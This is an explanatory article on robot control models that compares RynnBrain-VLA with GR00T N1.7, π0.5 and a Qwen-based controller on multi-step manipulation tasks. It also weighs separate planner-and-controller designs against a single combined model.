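Li and colleagues tested the new controller on three longer tasks. The robot had to sprinkle petals from a container, pour wine and put down the glass, or pick up spatulas. Each task has three to five parts, and an attempt succeeded only if the robot completed every part. The table shows how many of the 20 attempts at each task succeeded.

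| Controller | Petals | Wine | Spatulas | All 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based version | 13 | 13 | 10 | 36 (60%) |
| π0.5 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 39 (65%) |
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | 15 | 13 | 16 | 44 (73%) |
| RynnBrain-VLA, trained separately for each task | 17 | 16 | 19 | 52 (87%) |
| RynnBrain-VLA, trained on all tasks and robots | 17 | 19 | 19 | 55 (92%) |

The comparison with the Qwen-based version is stronger than the one in February. Both controllers were trained on the same recordings with the same settings, and the gap between 52 successes and 36 is too large to be due to chance. This is good evidence that RynnBrain's pretraining helps a controller, even when its instructions contain no coordinates.

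Li and colleagues also conclude that training on several robots together improves performance, but this is less certain because the whole gain is three extra successes in the wine task. The result does show that one model can control different robots without an obvious loss of performance. On the humanoid, RynnBrain-VLA pulled out a chair in 90 per cent of attempts, compared with 75 per cent for GR00T N1.7 with the same whole-body controller.

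### Two levels or one model?

The July controller learned each of its tasks from demonstrations and completed them without a planner. For tasks like these, a separate planner adds delay and another source of errors. But Plan-30B completed the hard table-clearing task, which is much longer, without any demonstrations of it.

The two results come from different tasks, so they don't show which design is better. A person carried out Plan's steps, while the July controller had to move a real robot. A fair comparison would test RynnBrain-VLA on the instruction "Bus the table" with and without Plan supplying the steps, using the same arm and training recordings. Neither DAMO report includes this experiment.

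Gong and colleagues argue for a single model that can perceive, plan, act and check its progress. They think systems made of separate models don't learn one shared understanding of the robot's situation. A single model can pass on its internal vectors, which may contain details of shape or position that Plan's sentence leaves out.

When they built their own system, they found that training on all the data at once made the different skills interfere with each other, and that a model could keep the knowledge for a task but answer in the wrong format. So they trained separate models for spatial questions, object localisation, navigation and progress estimation, merged the weights, and then briefly fine-tuned the merged model to restore the formats.

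The combined model did worse on R2R, where it reached the goal on 57.4 per cent of routes, compared with 62.2 per cent for a version specialised in navigation. On RxR, the two were almost equal, at 63.8 and 63.6 per cent.

The team also used more than one version of the model for arm control, although the name suggests a single model. The main model has 8 billion parameters, but for manipulation the team describes a smaller version built on Qwen3-VL-2B. They added a fast vision encoder and a module that produces movements, and trained only those parts. This version completed 98.2 per cent of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark. π0.5 scored 96.9 per cent, so it is hard to tell good designs apart on this benchmark. The team fine-tuned a different version for another simulated benchmark.

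The design also separates slow and fast processing. The large language model updates its representation of the task less often, while the fast encoder sends new visual information to the movement module at every control step. Both approaches therefore need some kind of split for speed, and they differ mainly in what passes between the parts.

Because Plan outputs text rather than internal vectors, a person can read it, draw the box on the picture and stop the arm before it picks up the wrong bowl. A laboratory can also replace the controller without retraining the planner, as long as the new one accepts the same format. These advantages matter most when mistakes have serious consequences or when several kinds of robot have to share one planner. A single model that both plans and controls is more attractive for tasks that depend on continuous feedback, such as pouring wine, because a box and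 a point can't describe how far to tilt the bottle.

The two approaches can also work together. In one demonstration, Gong and colleagues first located an object in the picture and moved the arm close to it, then switched to a learned controller for the final movements. The first stage needs only a rough position, and the second can correct it with live pictures, so missing depth and outdated coordinates matter less. They give no success rate for this demonstration.
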